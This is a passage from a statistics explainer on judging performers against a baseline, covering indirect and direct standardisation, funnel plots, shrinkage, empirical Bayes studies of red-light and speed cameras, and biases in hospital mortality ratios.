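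But a formula that needs less overlap still can't show how others would have done on cases that only one performer faces. The baseline for those cases comes entirely from that performer's own results, so E − O is zero however badly they went. Roessler, Schmitt and Schoffer (2021), in *Can we trust the standardized mortality ratio?*, give an example in which one hospital treats all 100 patients of one type, along with 50 of another type on whom it does worse than its peers. On their numbers, if its death rate for the 100 rises from 10% to 100%, O/E falls from 1.29 to 1.06, because the extra deaths also raise the baseline. They therefore recommend taking the expected rates from hospitals outside the comparison.

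### Three measures of the same kickers

In American football, a kicker attempts a field goal by trying to kick the ball between two posts. Susmann and D'Alessandro collected data on 11,523 attempts by 110 kickers in the National Football League from 2013 to 2023. They kept the 46 kickers with at least 100 attempts each, which left 9,786 attempts, of which 85.3% succeeded. The features were the distance of the kick, the temperature, the wind speed, whether the stadium was open, whether the surface was grass or artificial turf, and whether the game was in its last 30 seconds.

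The direct measure estimates how often each kicker would have scored if he had taken all 9,786 kicks. Evan McPherson, Tyler Bass and Justin Tucker have the highest estimated rates. Bass's estimated rate is higher than his raw success rate, which suggests that his kicks were harder than the league average. Phil Dawson ranks last, but the data cover only the end of his career, and his result is statistically indistinguishable from those of many other kickers.

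The indirect measure compares Bass mostly with kickers who get similar kicks. He and Stephen Gostkowski both had home stadiums with artificial turf, while Dawson's had grass, so Gostkowski counts for more than Dawson in Bass's baseline. Under random replacement, all 46 kickers count equally. Both measures test only whether each kicker beat his own baseline, and they don't rank the kickers against each other. Several kickers, including Tucker on both measures, beat their baselines by more than chance would easily explain, and none fell significantly below.

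Susmann and D'Alessandro attribute the lack of bad results to teams dropping poor kickers. Their baseball study supports this explanation. A weak batter can keep his place by fielding well, and several of the 84 regular batters in 2025 were significantly below both baselines.

The same selection affects what "replacement" means. The 64 kickers left out of the analysis had only 1,737 attempts in total, about 27 each. A random replacement in this study is therefore an established kicker, probably better than one a team could sign mid-season. A team that wants to know how much worse it would do without its kicker should use a weaker baseline, which would give a larger difference.

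The kickers' attempts overlapped enough in difficulty for all three measures, although coaches rarely let a kicker with a weak leg try from long range. Hospitals often overlap much less in the patients they treat. At the extreme, a children's hospital never treats adults.

### When the better performer ranks lower

Suppose the baseline failure rates are 5% for easy cases and 50% for hard ones, and two performers, C and D, each handle 1,000 cases. C has the lower failure rate on both kinds.

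| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| Easy / hard cases | 900 / 100 | 100 / 900 |
| Failure rate, easy cases | 4% | 4.5% |
| Failure rate, hard cases | 25% | 30% |
| Observed failures (O) | 61 | 274.5 |
| Expected failures (E) | 95 | 455 |
| Failures prevented (E − O) | 34 | 180.5 |
| O/E | 0.64 | 0.60 |

C is better than D at both easy and hard cases, yet D looks better on both E − O and O/E. If the two swapped cases, C would have 229 failures where D had 274.5 (a long-run average), and D would have 70.5 where C had 61. On a set with equal numbers of easy and hard cases, C would fail 14.5% of the time and D 17.25%. Direct standardisation puts C ahead on any mix of easy and hard cases, because C has the lower failure rate on each.

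The reversal happens because both performers beat the baseline by more on hard cases. C's failure rate is 0.8 times the baseline on easy cases and 0.5 times on hard ones. D's multiples are 0.9 and 0.6. Each performer's O/E is an average of their two multiples, weighted by the share of their expected failures that comes from each type of case. Hard cases account for 99% of D's expected failures, so D's O/E is almost exactly 0.6. They account for only 53% of C's, so the easy cases raise C's O/E to 0.64.

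If each performer's failure rates were the same multiple of the baseline for every kind of case, the case mix wouldn't affect O/E, and O/E would rank performers correctly. That is a strong condition, and a better risk model doesn't make it true. The ranking is still wrong even though the baseline rates for C and D are exactly right.

Roessler and colleagues prove that O/E can always fail in this way. They set five requirements for a fair measure, one of which is that a hospital with lower death rates for some patients and no higher ones for any should rank better. O/E meets two of the five if the expected rates come from outside hospitals, and none if they come from the hospitals being compared. In another of their examples, two hospitals do equally well with one group of patients, and the second hospital does better with the other group. The first group makes up a larger share of the worse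 hospital's caseload, so raising the baseline death rate for that group above 14% puts the worse hospital ahead.

The statistician Udny Yule warned in 1934 that indirect standardisation was safe only for comparing one population with one other, such as a hospital with its standard. *Hospital Standardized Mortality Ratio* describes hospitals, health authorities and the media still using indirectly standardised death ratios to rank hospitals.

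It is less clear how often this changes real rankings. Roessler and colleagues used only hypothetical examples. *Evaluating Risk-Adjusted Hospital Performance Using Large-Scale Data on Mortality Rates of Patients*, which covers intensive care, reports a correlation above 0.99 between direct rates for 124 hospitals and a form of indirect rate that reweights each hospital's expected deaths. This suggests that the choice of method matters less when hospitals treat similar patients. Because of the reweighting, however, the result doesn't show that plain O/E is reliable, and a correlation that high can still leave closely ranked hospitals in the wrong order.

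### Ranking when overlap is thin

Direct standardisation fixes the ranking of C and D, but it needs results from everyone being compared on every type of case. Roessler, Schulte and colleagues (2022), in *Multilevel Quality Indicators (MQI)*, say that hospitals almost never satisfy this. They instead use a statistical model in which each hospital shifts the log-odds of a bad outcome by its own fixed amount. The model can then predict what would happen if all patients went to a hospital identical to the one being rated, including kinds of patients that hospital has never treated. In tests on simulated data, mostly with 200 hospitals averaging ten patients each, the model identified the hospitals' true performance better than O/E in almost every scenario.

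However, each simulated hospital shifted all its patients' log-odds by the same amount, so the model was extrapolating under the same rule that had produced the data. A real hospital may be good with routine patients and poor with complicated ones. *On shrinkage and model extrapolation in the evaluation of clinical center performance* raises the related worry that direct standardisation may judge a centre on patients it is unlikely to treat.

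Another approach is to match on difficulty alone. *Direct risk standardisation* (Nicholl, Jacques and Campbell, 2013) used data on 6 million admissions to 146 English hospitals and a model with more than 5,000 combinations of patient features. No hospital could be expected to have patients in every combination, so the paper used the model to predict each patient's risk of death and grouped patients into risk bands. It then calculated each hospital's death rate in each band and averaged these rates using the same weights for every hospital. Most hospitals will have some patients in each band. The weakness is that two patients with a 20% risk may have it for different reasons, and a hospital may be better at treating one than the other.

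McClean, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing causal parameters with many treatments and positivity violations*, asked how much overlap a fair comparison needs. Their criterion is that if one performer does better than another on every kind of case, the measure must rank the first higher, regardless of how other performers do. The indirect measure can always be estimated but fails this criterion, as C and D illustrate. They prove that a measure can both meet the criterion and be estimated only if there are some cases that every performer could have faced.

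When there are, they suggest a *trimmed* measure. It gives performer a all the cases that everybody could have faced, and leaves the others with whoever usually handles them:

trimmed(a) = Avg[μ(a, X) for shared cases, m(X) for the rest]

The m(X) part is the same for every performer, so any difference between two scores comes from the shared cases. This is probably the safest basis for a ranking, but it doesn't measure performance outside the overlap. If only D gets the hardest cases, the trimmed measure can't show whether C would have coped with them. If the list includes both a children's hospital and one that treats only adults, they share no cases, so no measure can rank the whole list fairly.

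### Beyond comparison with colleagues

A baseline can also come from a definition, as when safety engineers compare a driverless car with a model of an ideal driver who is always attentive. E is then the number of failures the ideal performer would still have had. E − O will usually be negative, and its size shows how much room there is to improve. William Farr's healthiest districts were a similar standard, except that real populations had achieved those death rates. An ideal may be one that nobody has ever matched, so the result depends heavily on how demanding the definition is.

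None of these standards shows what an intervention is worth compared with having none. For that, let A be 1 for protected cases and 0 for unprotected ones. The baseline is

Avg[μ(0, X) | A = 1]

This baseline is the failure rate of unprotected cases, weighted to match the mix of protected cases. Susmann and D'Alessandro treat it as the simplest version of their replacement measure, with two "performers", one of which is no treatment. The overlap assumption now requires every kind of protected case to have had some chance of going unprotected.

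If every document gets a reviewer, there are no data on μ(0, X), so a baseline learned from those documents can't show the effect of reviewing. More records of the same sort or a more flexible model won't help. In B's original pile of 20 easy and 80 hard documents, an average reviewer would miss 41 faults and authors working alone would miss 76, so an average reviewer prevents 35 failures. The review records would be identical if authors working alone missed only 4% of the easy faults and 45% of the hard ones, but they would then miss 36.8 in total, and an average reviewer would make things slightly worse.

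The missing results have to come from unreviewed documents, such as those from the months before reviewing began, those from a period when the reviewers were away, or a random sample released without review. If an organisation skips review only for documents it considers safe, the unreviewed documents will be easier cases than the reviewed ones, in ways the records may not show.

Sometimes the baseline can be worked out without data. If every case would certainly fail without protection, as with shots at an empty goal, then E is the number of cases and 1 − O/E is the raw save rate. A keeper's raw save rate therefore measures the keeper's effect compared with an empty goal on the shots that keeper faced.

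## Separating an effect from chance

An average reviewer given Reviewer B's 20 easy and 80 hard documents would be expected to miss 41 faults, but might miss 36 in one such set and 45 in another. B missed 30, which is 11 fewer than expected. Whether B should be credited with preventing those 11 failures depends on how often luck alone would produce a gap that large.

### How far luck moves the count

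Let Yᵢ be 1 if case i ends in failure and 0 if it does not, and let pᵢ be its difficulty. The variance of Yᵢ is its average squared distance from pᵢ. That distance is 1 − pᵢ when the case fails, which has probability pᵢ, and it is pᵢ otherwise. So

Var(Yᵢ) = pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)² + (1 − pᵢ)pᵢ² = pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

If the cases are independent, their variances add up:

Var(O) = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

The square root of this is the standard deviation, a typical size for the gap between O and E when the baseline is right and the performer is exactly as good as the baseline. For the two reviewers:

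- A: 90 × 0.05 × 0.95 + 10 × 0.50 × 0.50 = 6.8, so the standard deviation is 2.6
- B: 20 × 0.05 × 0.95 + 80 × 0.50 × 0.50 = 21.0, so the standard deviation is 4.6

A's −0.5 is 0.2 standard deviations from zero, so it is no evidence that A is worse than average. B's 11 is 2.4 standard deviations from zero, and an average reviewer would do that well on about one pile in 100.

For a given E, the variance is largest when every case is equally difficult, so the totals alone give an upper limit on the variance. David De Gea faced 142 shots with 38 expected goals. The variance is therefore at most 142 × 0.268 × 0.732 = 27.8, and the standard deviation is at most 5.3. The 13 goals he saved relative to expectation are at least 2.5 standard deviations from zero.

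When every pᵢ is small, pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is almost equal to pᵢ, so the standard deviation is close to √E. Rare failures therefore make it hard to show that anyone is better than average, a problem that also affects tests of AI models. The brain surgeon with 14 operations had no recurrences when 1.29 were expected. No result could be better, but an average surgeon would match it about a quarter of the time.

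### What the standard deviation leaves out

The standard deviation of 4.6 for B is right only if the baseline probabilities are exact, but in practice they are estimated from a limited number of cases. Suppose the 50% miss rate for hard documents came from 100 documents. Its standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 percentage points, which is 4 failures over B's 80 hard documents. The standard deviation of E − O rises to √(21 + 16) = 6.1, so B's difference of 11 is only 1.8 standard deviations from zero. This error affects everyone who gets hard documents, so if the 50% is too high, they will all look better than they are.

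The formula also assumes that cases are independent. Suppose B's hard documents came in eight batches of ten, each from one team, and the results for any two documents in a batch have a correlation of 0.1. The variance for the hard documents is then 1.9 times as large (1 + 9 × 0.1), which again puts B 1.8 standard deviations from zero. With both problems at once, B is 1.5 standard deviations from zero.

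Comparing many performers makes it more likely that at least one will stand out by chance. If 50 reviewers are all exactly average and each gets a pile like B's, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of them does as well as B. A common precaution is to divide the usual 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. With 50 reviewers, this requires a gap of about 3.3 standard deviations, which B doesn't reach. The correction is needed if somebody noticed B by looking down a list, but not if B was the only reviewer anyone had planned to test. It is also needed for De Gea, who stood out because he was top of the league. Among 20 equally good keepers, the best would be at least 2.5 standard deviations ahead about 12% of the time.

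### Funnel plots

A *funnel plot* shows a whole group of performers along with the range that luck allows each of them. Each performer is a dot, with E on the horizontal axis and O/E on the vertical axis. Curves above and below 1 mark the range in which, for example, 95% of average performers would fall. For rare failures, the curves are roughly at

1 ± 1.96 / √E

The control limits on a funnel plot are far apart on the left, where the expected number of events (E) is small, and come together on the right, forming a funnel. The statistician David Spiegelhalter set out the method for comparing institutions in a 2005 paper. CRAN's *Funnel Plots for Indirectly-standardised ratios*, a guide to software for drawing funnel plots, recommends them over league tables. However, a funnel plot doesn't make the dots comparable with each other, because each performer still has a different case mix.

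B's failures are not rare, so the exact standard deviation, 4.6, is better than √E. The 95% limits for B are 1 ± 1.96 × 4.6 / 41, or 0.78 and 1.22. B's ratio of 0.73 is outside these limits but inside the 99.8% limits of 0.65 and 1.35. Analysts often draw both pairs because 95% limits produce many false alarms. If 118 hospital trusts were all exactly average, about six would fall outside the 95% limits.

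Falling inside the limits is weak evidence that a small hospital is average. If a hospital has five expected deaths a year and its true death rate is 50% above the baseline, it will be above the upper 95% limit only about one year in seven. A hospital with 2,500 expected deaths will be above the limit half the time if its true rate is 4% above the baseline. A risk model is unlikely to be accurate to within 4%, so a hospital that large may fall outside the limits only because the model is imperfect.

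When performers vary by more than luck can explain, statisticians call the results *over-dispersed*. REF's *Methods for Comparing Clinical Outcomes across Institutions*, a case study from Britain's national assessment of university research, attributes this partly to the unavoidable limits of risk adjustment. One remedy is to multiply the width of the funnel by a constant. Another is to assume that the performers' true ratios vary around 1 with some standard deviation τ, which changes the limits to

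1 ± 1.96 √(1/E + τ²)

The funnel then stops narrowing once E is large. With τ set to 0.1, the limits are:

| Expected failures | Limits from luck alone | Limits with τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.61 to 1.39 | 0.56 to 1.44 |
| 100 | 0.80 to 1.20 | 0.72 to 1.28 |
| 2,500 | 0.96 to 1.04 | 0.80 to 1.20 |

*Stafford Hospital*, an article in the statistics magazine *Significance*, compares two ways of setting the range for England's hospital mortality indicator and finds that they put very different numbers of trusts above it. The wider limits are fairer if τ comes from flaws in the risk model. But if τ comes from real differences in care, some bad hospitals fall within those limits because many others are equally bad.

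### Shrinkage

A funnel plot shows whether a performer's record is surprising, but it doesn't estimate the performer's long-run failure rate. The observed ratio is a poor estimate of that rate when there are few cases. For example, the brain surgeon with no recurrences so far will eventually have some.

Car insurance has the same problem. *Empirical Bayes*, a textbook chapter, uses the claims that 9,461 policyholders made in one year to estimate how many each would make in the next:

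| Claims this year | Policyholders | Expected next year, Robbins' formula | Expected next year, gamma model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7,840 | 0.168 | 0.164 |
| 1 | 1,317 | 0.363 | 0.398 |
| 2 | 239 | 0.527 | 0.633 |
| 3 | 42 | 1.33 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 14 | 1.43 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 4 | 6.00 | 1.34 |
| 6 | 4 | 1.75 | 1.57 |

Robbins' formula needs no assumption about how risky the policyholders are. Suppose each has a long-run rate θ, and claims follow a Poisson distribution, so the chance of x claims is e^(−θ)θˣ/x!. Multiplying that chance by θ gives x + 1 times the chance of x + 1 claims. Averaging over all policyholders, the expected rate for those with x claims is

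(x + 1) × (number with x + 1 claims) / (number with x claims)

For people with no claims, the formula gives 1 × 1,317 / 7,840 = 0.168. Its estimates become erratic for claim counts that few people have, such as the 6.00. The gamma model assumes that the long-run rates follow a smooth curve called a gamma distribution. Each estimate is then a weighted average of the overall mean of 0.21 claims (about 77% of the weight) and the person's own count (23%).

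This is *shrinkage*: it pulls each estimate towards the mean of the group. For performers with different numbers of cases, suppose the true ratios have a mean of 1 and a variance of k. The shrunken ratio is

w × 1 + (1 − w) × O/E, where w = 1/(1 + kE)

If k is 0.1, w is 0.89 for the surgeon with 1.29 expected recurrences, so that surgeon's ratio moves from 0 to 0.89. For a surgeon with 100 times as many expected recurrences, a ratio of 0.75 would move only to 0.77.

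Shrinkage makes the estimates more accurate on average, but it can be unfair to individuals. Excellent and dangerous surgeons both look nearly average if they have few patients. If surgeons who operate rarely tend to have worse results, shrinking their estimates towards the mean for all surgeons tends to make them look better than they are, so their estimates should move towards the mean for other infrequent surgeons instead.

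### Regression to the mean

Suppose the insurer sent the 239 people with two claims on a driving course. On either estimate in the table, their claims would fall by about 70% the next year even if the course had no effect. These people are riskier than average, but most of them were also unlucky, and their bad luck will not usually recur, which is called *regression to the mean*. Maher (2015) gives an example from golf in *If we want safer roads, we need higher standards in casualty data analysis*. The ten leading players after two rounds of the Open score about four strokes a round worse in the last two.

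Evaluations of safeguards are especially prone to regression to the mean because organisations tend to add safeguards after a bad spell. Councils put cameras where there have just been many crashes, and a company may add a review stage after a run of mistakes. Comparing the months before and after then makes the return to normal look like the safeguard's effect. Removing a safeguard can create the same bias. If a manager drops a check after an unusually quiet year, failures will probably rise anyway, and the check will look more valuable than it was.

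Elvik (1997) found that many studies of accident blackspots made this simple before-and-after comparison, although researchers had documented regression to the mean on roads as early as 1939. One way to avoid the problem is to treat a random half of the qualifying sites, since both halves will regress equally. Another is to start the baseline period after the decision to treat a site. Transport Scotland recommends this for speed cameras, but says it rarely happens. Most evaluators therefore have to estimate how many crashes a site would have had without treatment.

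### The empirical Bayes before-and-after method

The road-safety researcher Ezra Hauer developed the usual way of separating an effect from chance, the empirical Bayes method. In *Estimating Safety by the Empirical Bayes Method*, Hauer, Harwood and colleagues say that it corrects for regression to the mean and gives more precise estimates than two or three years of crash records can. *Before–After Evaluations* still calls it the gold standard, and *Beyond Empirical Bayes* (2026) says the main American highway safety manual uses it.

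The method applies shrinkage to a site's crash record, but pulls it towards a prediction for similar sites instead of an overall mean. The analyst first fits a crash model to untreated sites. A simple one is

μ = α × trafficᵝ

where μ is the predicted number of crashes, and α and β come from the data. Similar sites still differ in ways the model omits. Suppose their true crash rates vary around μ with variance kμ². Luck adds a variance of μ, so the total variance in their crash counts is μ + kμ². The weight on the model is the share of this that is due to luck:

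w = μ / (μ + kμ²) = 1 / (1 + kμ)

The expected number of crashes in the period before treatment is then

wμ + (1 − w) × (crashes recorded at the site)

Suppose the model predicts 12 crashes, k is 0.2, and the site had 24 crashes before treatment and 15 in an equal period afterwards. Then w = 1 / (1 + 0.2 × 12) = 0.294, and the expected count is 0.294 × 12 + 0.706 × 24 = 20.5. If traffic and general conditions stayed the same, this is also E for the period after treatment.

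| Baseline | Expected after treatment | Observed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The site's own record | 24 | 15 | −37.5% |
| The crash model | 12 | 15 | +25% |
| Empirical Bayes | 20.5 | 15 | −27% |

Using only the site's record means assuming that the bad luck is permanent, but relying on the model alone ignores the evidence that this site is more dangerous than similar ones. If the model predicted only 4 crashes, w would be 0.56, because a count that small provides less information about the site.

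A fall of 27% at a single site could easily be due to chance. The variance of the empirical Bayes estimate is (1 − w) times the estimate, so its standard deviation is 3.8. The number of crashes after treatment also varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 4.5. The combined standard deviation is 5.9, which is larger than the gap of 5.5 between expected and observed crashes. At 100 sites with the same figures, the total gap would be about nine standard deviations, so evaluators add up E and O over many sites.

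If conditions change, the analyst multiplies the expected count by the model's prediction for the later period divided by its prediction for the earlier one. This requires a realistic value of β. *Beyond Empirical Bayes* estimated β from 2.9 million crashes on Ohio's roads from 2013 to 2025, and found values between 0.49 and 0.70 depending on the type of road, or 0.58 overall. At 0.58, doubling the traffic raises crashes by about 50%. An evaluator who compared crashes per vehicle would expect crashes to double, and would conclude that a useless treatment had cut them by a quarter. The model must also be up to date, and Hirst (2003) warns that trends in accidents make this difficult. If roads are getting safer everywhere, an old model predicts too many crashes, and the evaluator wrongly attributes the difference to the treatment.

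The standard method also treats α, β, k and the traffic figures as known, but in Ohio only 31% of the 408,304 road segments had measured traffic. *Beyond Empirical Bayes* estimates all the unknowns together, using each segment's crashes as evidence about its traffic. In a simulation with a true β of 0.7, this method estimated 0.701. Filling in the missing traffic first and then fitting the crash model gave 0.389, with an error margin that excluded 0.7. *Beyond Empirical Bayes* still recommends the simpler standard method where its assumptions hold.

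Choosing the similar sites is usually harder than the arithmetic. Suppose the sites that engineers would consider for treatment average 18 crashes, not 12, because engineers notice hazards that the model omits. The expected count in the example is then 22.7, and the estimated fall in crashes is 34%.

### Red-light cameras in the United States

The Federal Highway Administration's *Safety Evaluation of Red-Light Cameras* (2005) applied the method to 132 junctions in seven American cities and counties. Red-light cameras should prevent right-angle crashes, in which a driver runs the light and hits crossing traffic, but they can also make drivers brake suddenly and get hit from behind.

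| Crashes | Expected without cameras (E) | Observed (O) | E − O | Change (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-angle, all | 1,542 | 1,163 | 379 | −24.6% (2.9) |
| Right-angle, definite injury | 351 | 296 | 55 | −15.7% (5.9) |
| Rear-end, all | 2,521 | 2,896 | −375 | +14.9% (3.0) |
| Rear-end, definite injury | 131 | 163 | −32 | +24.0% (11.6) |

Chance is unlikely to explain either of the main changes, which are about eight and five standard errors from zero. Rear-end crashes rose in all seven places, but the rise was more than two standard errors in only two of them. The change in right-angle crashes ranged from a 40% fall to almost no change.

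Adding the two types gives four crashes prevented, which would suggest that the cameras did nothing if all crashes counted equally. But right-angle crashes that cause injury cost more, at about $64,000 each compared with $54,000 for rear-end ones. After weighting crashes by cost, the study estimated a benefit of about $39,000 per junction per year, or $50,000 excluding crashes that only damaged property. The result therefore depends on the weights as well as the baseline. It also depends on the junction, since cameras are most useful where right-angle crashes are common and rear-end ones are not. An empirical Bayes study of cameras in Virginia from MAUTC, a university transport centre, found a fall of 25% to 34% in red-light crashes, but a rise of 5% to 13% in crashes overall.

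The Federal Highway Administration estimated a smaller effect on right-angle crashes than many earlier studies had. The agency argued that most earlier studies had methodological flaws, and that some had exaggerated the benefits by ignoring regression to the mean.

The study could have underestimated the cameras' effect, because drivers who know a city has cameras, but not where they are, may be more careful at every junction. A baseline from junctions without cameras would then predict too few crashes. To limit this problem, the researchers took the trend over time from junctions without traffic lights. They then checked nearby signalled junctions without cameras, which had 3,140 right-angle crashes compared with 3,430 expected, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation. But rear-end crashes were only slightly higher than expected, at 3,873 compared with 3,802. If drivers had been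 braking harder for fear of cameras, rear-end crashes should have risen more, so the researchers considered the evidence for a wider effect weak.

### Speed cameras in Britain

In June 2004, Darling (2004), then transport secretary, told Parliament that Britain's speed cameras had cut deaths and serious injuries at camera sites by 40%. The next evaluation, *The national safety camera programme* by Gains, Nordstrom and colleagues, covered 38 areas up to March 2004 and estimated the cut at 42%. Local Transport Today's *Cameras 'do save lives'* (2010) notes that the researchers admitted this figure included some regression to the mean. The programme's rules nearly guaranteed that, because a site needed a minimum number of recent collisions to qualify, and the years used to count them often overlapped with the baseline period.

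The evaluation included an empirical Bayes analysis, but only 216 urban sites had suitable data. *The Effectiveness of Speed Cameras* (Allsop, 2010), a review for a motoring charity, gives the results. At sites with fixed cameras, fatal and serious collisions fell by 38.9% after allowing for the national trend, and by 23.5% after also allowing for regression to the mean. At sites with mobile cameras, the corresponding falls were 51.6% and 17.6%. Maher, who worked on this analysis, summarises the correction as reducing the estimated fall from 50% to 20%.

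Allsop thought the correction was probably too large. The crash model used all the main roads with 30 or 40 mph limits in six counties, and included only traffic, length and the number of minor junctions. Camera sites, however, needed a history of speed-related collisions, and local engineers and police had picked them from a longer list. Allsop argued that such sites would have more crashes than typical roads even in a normal year. A higher prediction would increase the estimated effect of the cameras, as in the worked example with 18 crashes instead of 12. Maher and his co-author Linda Mountain replied that speeding at the camera sites was not unusual for roads with those limits. That answers only part of the objection, since the engineers may have known about other dangers.

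The 216 sites were also unrepresentative. Two-thirds of those with fixed cameras were in Staffordshire, where deaths and serious injuries at camera sites had risen by 5.2%, whereas they had fallen by 46.8% at urban fixed-camera sites nationally.

Allsop also looked at figures from six areas for the three years before the baseline period. Deaths and serious injuries, or collisions causing them, had risen from 757 to 910 at sites that later got cameras, when the national trend implied a fall to about 681. The baseline was therefore about a third too high in those areas. He also used traffic speeds, which had fallen by 16% at fixed urban sites. Research on many roads suggests that deaths and serious injuries vary with about the cube of average speed, which implies a 41% reduction at those sites, since 0.84³ is 0.59.

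| Basis for the estimate | Fixed urban cameras | Mobile urban cameras |
|---|---|---|
| National trend only | 46.8% | 34.9% |
| Correction from the 216 sites | 29.8% | 9.7% |
| Correction from earlier years' records | 29.1% | 13.2% |
| Prediction from lower speeds | 41% | 10% |
| Allsop's judgement | 35% to 40% | 15% to 30% |

The figures are reductions in the number of people killed or seriously injured. For mobile cameras, Allsop's range is higher than all three corrected estimates above it. He reasoned that slower traffic should help more at sites with a history of speed-related collisions than on ordinary roads. That is plausible, but a sceptic could reasonably prefer 10% to 13%. Allsop added that the ranges leave out sampling error, which is probably much larger. Including rural sites, he estimated that cameras saved about 1,000 people from death or serious injury in the year to March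 2004.

Allsop and the camera critic Dave Finney later used a simpler method that doesn't need a crash model. It divides each site's history into the period before the bad spell, the bad spell that led to the site's selection, any gap before the camera arrived, and the period afterwards. Comparing only the first and last periods removes regression to the mean. According to TransportXtra's *DfT endorses new method to measure speed camera impacts*, the transport department's head of statistics called the approach "straightforward and logical".

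The weakness, as Maher points out, is that the records usually give the date of installation but not the years that led to the site's selection. If the analyst guesses those years wrongly, the "before" period includes part of the bad spell. Allsop recommended going back four years before installation. Using data from ten areas, Maher estimated that cameras cut fatal and serious collisions by 25%, close to Allsop's result. In London, Maher had to go back five years, and then found no significant effect. London's transport authority had claimed a 58% fall in deaths and serious injuries at its camera sites, but the fall across the city was about the same.

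More recent researchers have also modelled where authorities put cameras, much as Bajons and Kook added a second regression for who takes each shot. Road Safety GB's *Speed cameras deliver 'significant reduction in road traffic accidents'* describes a study with 4,787 comparison points that combines a model of collisions with a model of camera placement. If either model is right, the estimate should be sound. But both models can use only the recorded data about each site, which rarely include a police officer's local knowledge.

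## Difficulty the baseline misses and records the intervention changes

Hospital records, like the crash records for camera sites, omit much of what people on the spot know, including what a doctor can see at the bedside. Hospitals also write these records themselves, so their recording habits and choices affect how many deaths a model predicts.

### How a hospital's ratio is computed

The *hospital standardised mortality ratio* (HSMR) is O/E multiplied by 100, so a hospital with 1,100 deaths and 1,000 expected deaths has an HSMR of 110. Mohammed, Deeks and colleagues (2009), in *Evidence of methodological bias in hospital standardised mortality ratios*, describe how the Dr Foster Unit at Imperial College London calculated it for English hospitals. The unit used 56 groups of diagnoses that account for 80% of hospital deaths. Logistic regression gave each patient a risk of dying in hospital,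 based on:

- age, sex and the deprivation of the patient's home area
- the main diagnosis
- whether the admission was an emergency, and how many emergency admissions the patient had in the previous year
- whether the patient went to a palliative-care specialty, which relieves symptoms instead of trying to cure the disease
- the Charlson index, a score from 0 to 6 for the patient's other illnesses

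The sum of these risks is E. The official English indicator, the SHMI, works similarly but also counts deaths within 30 days of discharge. It has used 142 diagnosis groups since 2019, according to NHS Digital's *Summary Hospital-level Mortality Indicator (SHMI) is updated*.

Both ratios rely on administrative records, which hospitals already keep for every admission. Hogan, Zipfel and colleagues point out in *Avoidability of hospital deaths and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios* (2015) that these records don't show how severe a patient's main illness was. Scott adds that hospitals are inconsistent in recording dementia, heart failure, severe obesity, frailty and disability.

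### Severity that looks like bad care

Two stroke patients of the same age can get the same predicted risk even if one is talking and the other is unconscious. A hospital that receives more unconscious patients will have more deaths than the model predicts, and the excess will look like bad care. Unlike chance variation, this error doesn't shrink as the number of patients grows.

The choice of data can change E substantially. *A Comparison of Administrative and Physiologic Predictive Models* covers 556 intensive-care patients at two American teaching hospitals. A model using administrative data predicted that 85 of them (15.3%) would die, while a model using physiological measurements predicted 137 deaths (24.6%). If 110 had died, O/E would have been 1.29 with the first model and 0.80 with the second. The models' predictions were close for low-risk patients and diverged as the risk rose,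 so the choice of data probably matters most for hospitals with many critically ill patients.

Omitting severity distorts hospital comparisons less when hospitals receive a similar mix of mild and severe cases. *The impact of disease severity adjustment on hospital standardised mortality ratios* covers 17,700 stroke patients at 176 hospitals in New South Wales, with severity measured at each patient's first contact with the health service. Adding severity improved the model's ranking of patients by risk, raising the area under its ROC curve from 0.75 to 0.82. But it changed the classification of only 11% of hospitals on a funnel plot with 95% limits, and 3% with 99% limits. The limits were wide because there were only about 100 patients per hospital, so severity might change more classifications among larger hospitals.

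### When accepted models disagree

Analysts can adjust for severity with many different scoring systems. Iezzoni, Ash and colleagues (1996), in *Judging hospitals by severity-adjusted mortality rates*, applied ten of them to 11,880 adults admitted to 100 American hospitals with heart attacks in 1991. They fitted a separate logistic regression for each score, which gave every hospital ten expected death rates. For 32 hospitals, observed deaths differed significantly from expected deaths under some scores but not others. Scores based on full medical records often disagreed with scores based on the summaries that hospitals write at discharge.

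Some of this disagreement is to be expected with so few deaths per hospital. *Predicting who dies depends on how severity is measured*, which uses the same number of patients from 100 hospitals, reports 1,574 deaths, so an average hospital had about 119 patients and 16 deaths. A small change in E can move a hospital near the threshold across it, and ten scores give ten chances for that to happen. The scores also agreed more often than they would by chance.

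But results from different models can differ by much more than that. Scott describes a comparison of four models at 83 American hospitals. Under one model, 28 hospitals had high death rates, and 12 of those had low death rates under at least one of the other models.

Landon, Iezzoni and Ash (1996), in another paper titled *Judging hospitals by severity-adjusted mortality rates*, got a more reassuring result for heart bypass surgery. They applied 14 severity measures to 7,765 patients at 38 hospitals, and the choice of measure made little difference to how the hospitals compared. This may be because patients whom surgeons accept for the same operation differ less than heart attack patients do.

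Few researchers check how much their choice of model matters. In *What is the empirical evidence that hospitals with higher-risk adjusted mortality rates provide poorer quality care?*, Pitches, Mohammed and Lilford (2007) found only six studies that had recalculated death rates with a different method. They repeat another writer's sardonic remark that a hospital could try several methods and publish the most flattering result. An evaluator can prevent this by choosing the main model before seeing the results, then reporting how the conclusion changes under other reasonable models.

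### When adjustment adds bias

Adjusting with a baseline that leaves out a risk factor is usually still better than not adjusting at all. But adjusting can make the comparison worse when the same entry in the records means different things in different hospitals. Assuming that the entry means the same thing everywhere is called the *constant risk fallacy*.

Suppose two hospitals, North and South, each admit 1,000 patients. At each, 500 patients have a chronic illness and a 20% risk of death, and the other 500 have a 4% risk. Both provide the same care, and 120 patients die at each. North records every chronic illness, but South records only half of them. The baseline assigns a 20% risk to patients with a recorded illness and 4% to everyone else.

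| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a recorded illness | 500 | 250 |
| Patients without one | 500 | 750 |
| Observed deaths (O) | 120 | 120 |
| Raw death rate | 12% | 12% |
| Expected deaths (E) | 120 | 80 |
| O/E | 1.00 | 1.50 |

The raw rates correctly show no difference, while the adjusted ratios make South look 50% worse. If both hospitals recorded only half of the illnesses, their ratios would be equal again, so the bias comes from the difference in recording. Mohammed and colleagues give a similar example with seven levels of illness, in which under-recording alone raises a hospital's ratio from 100 to 202.

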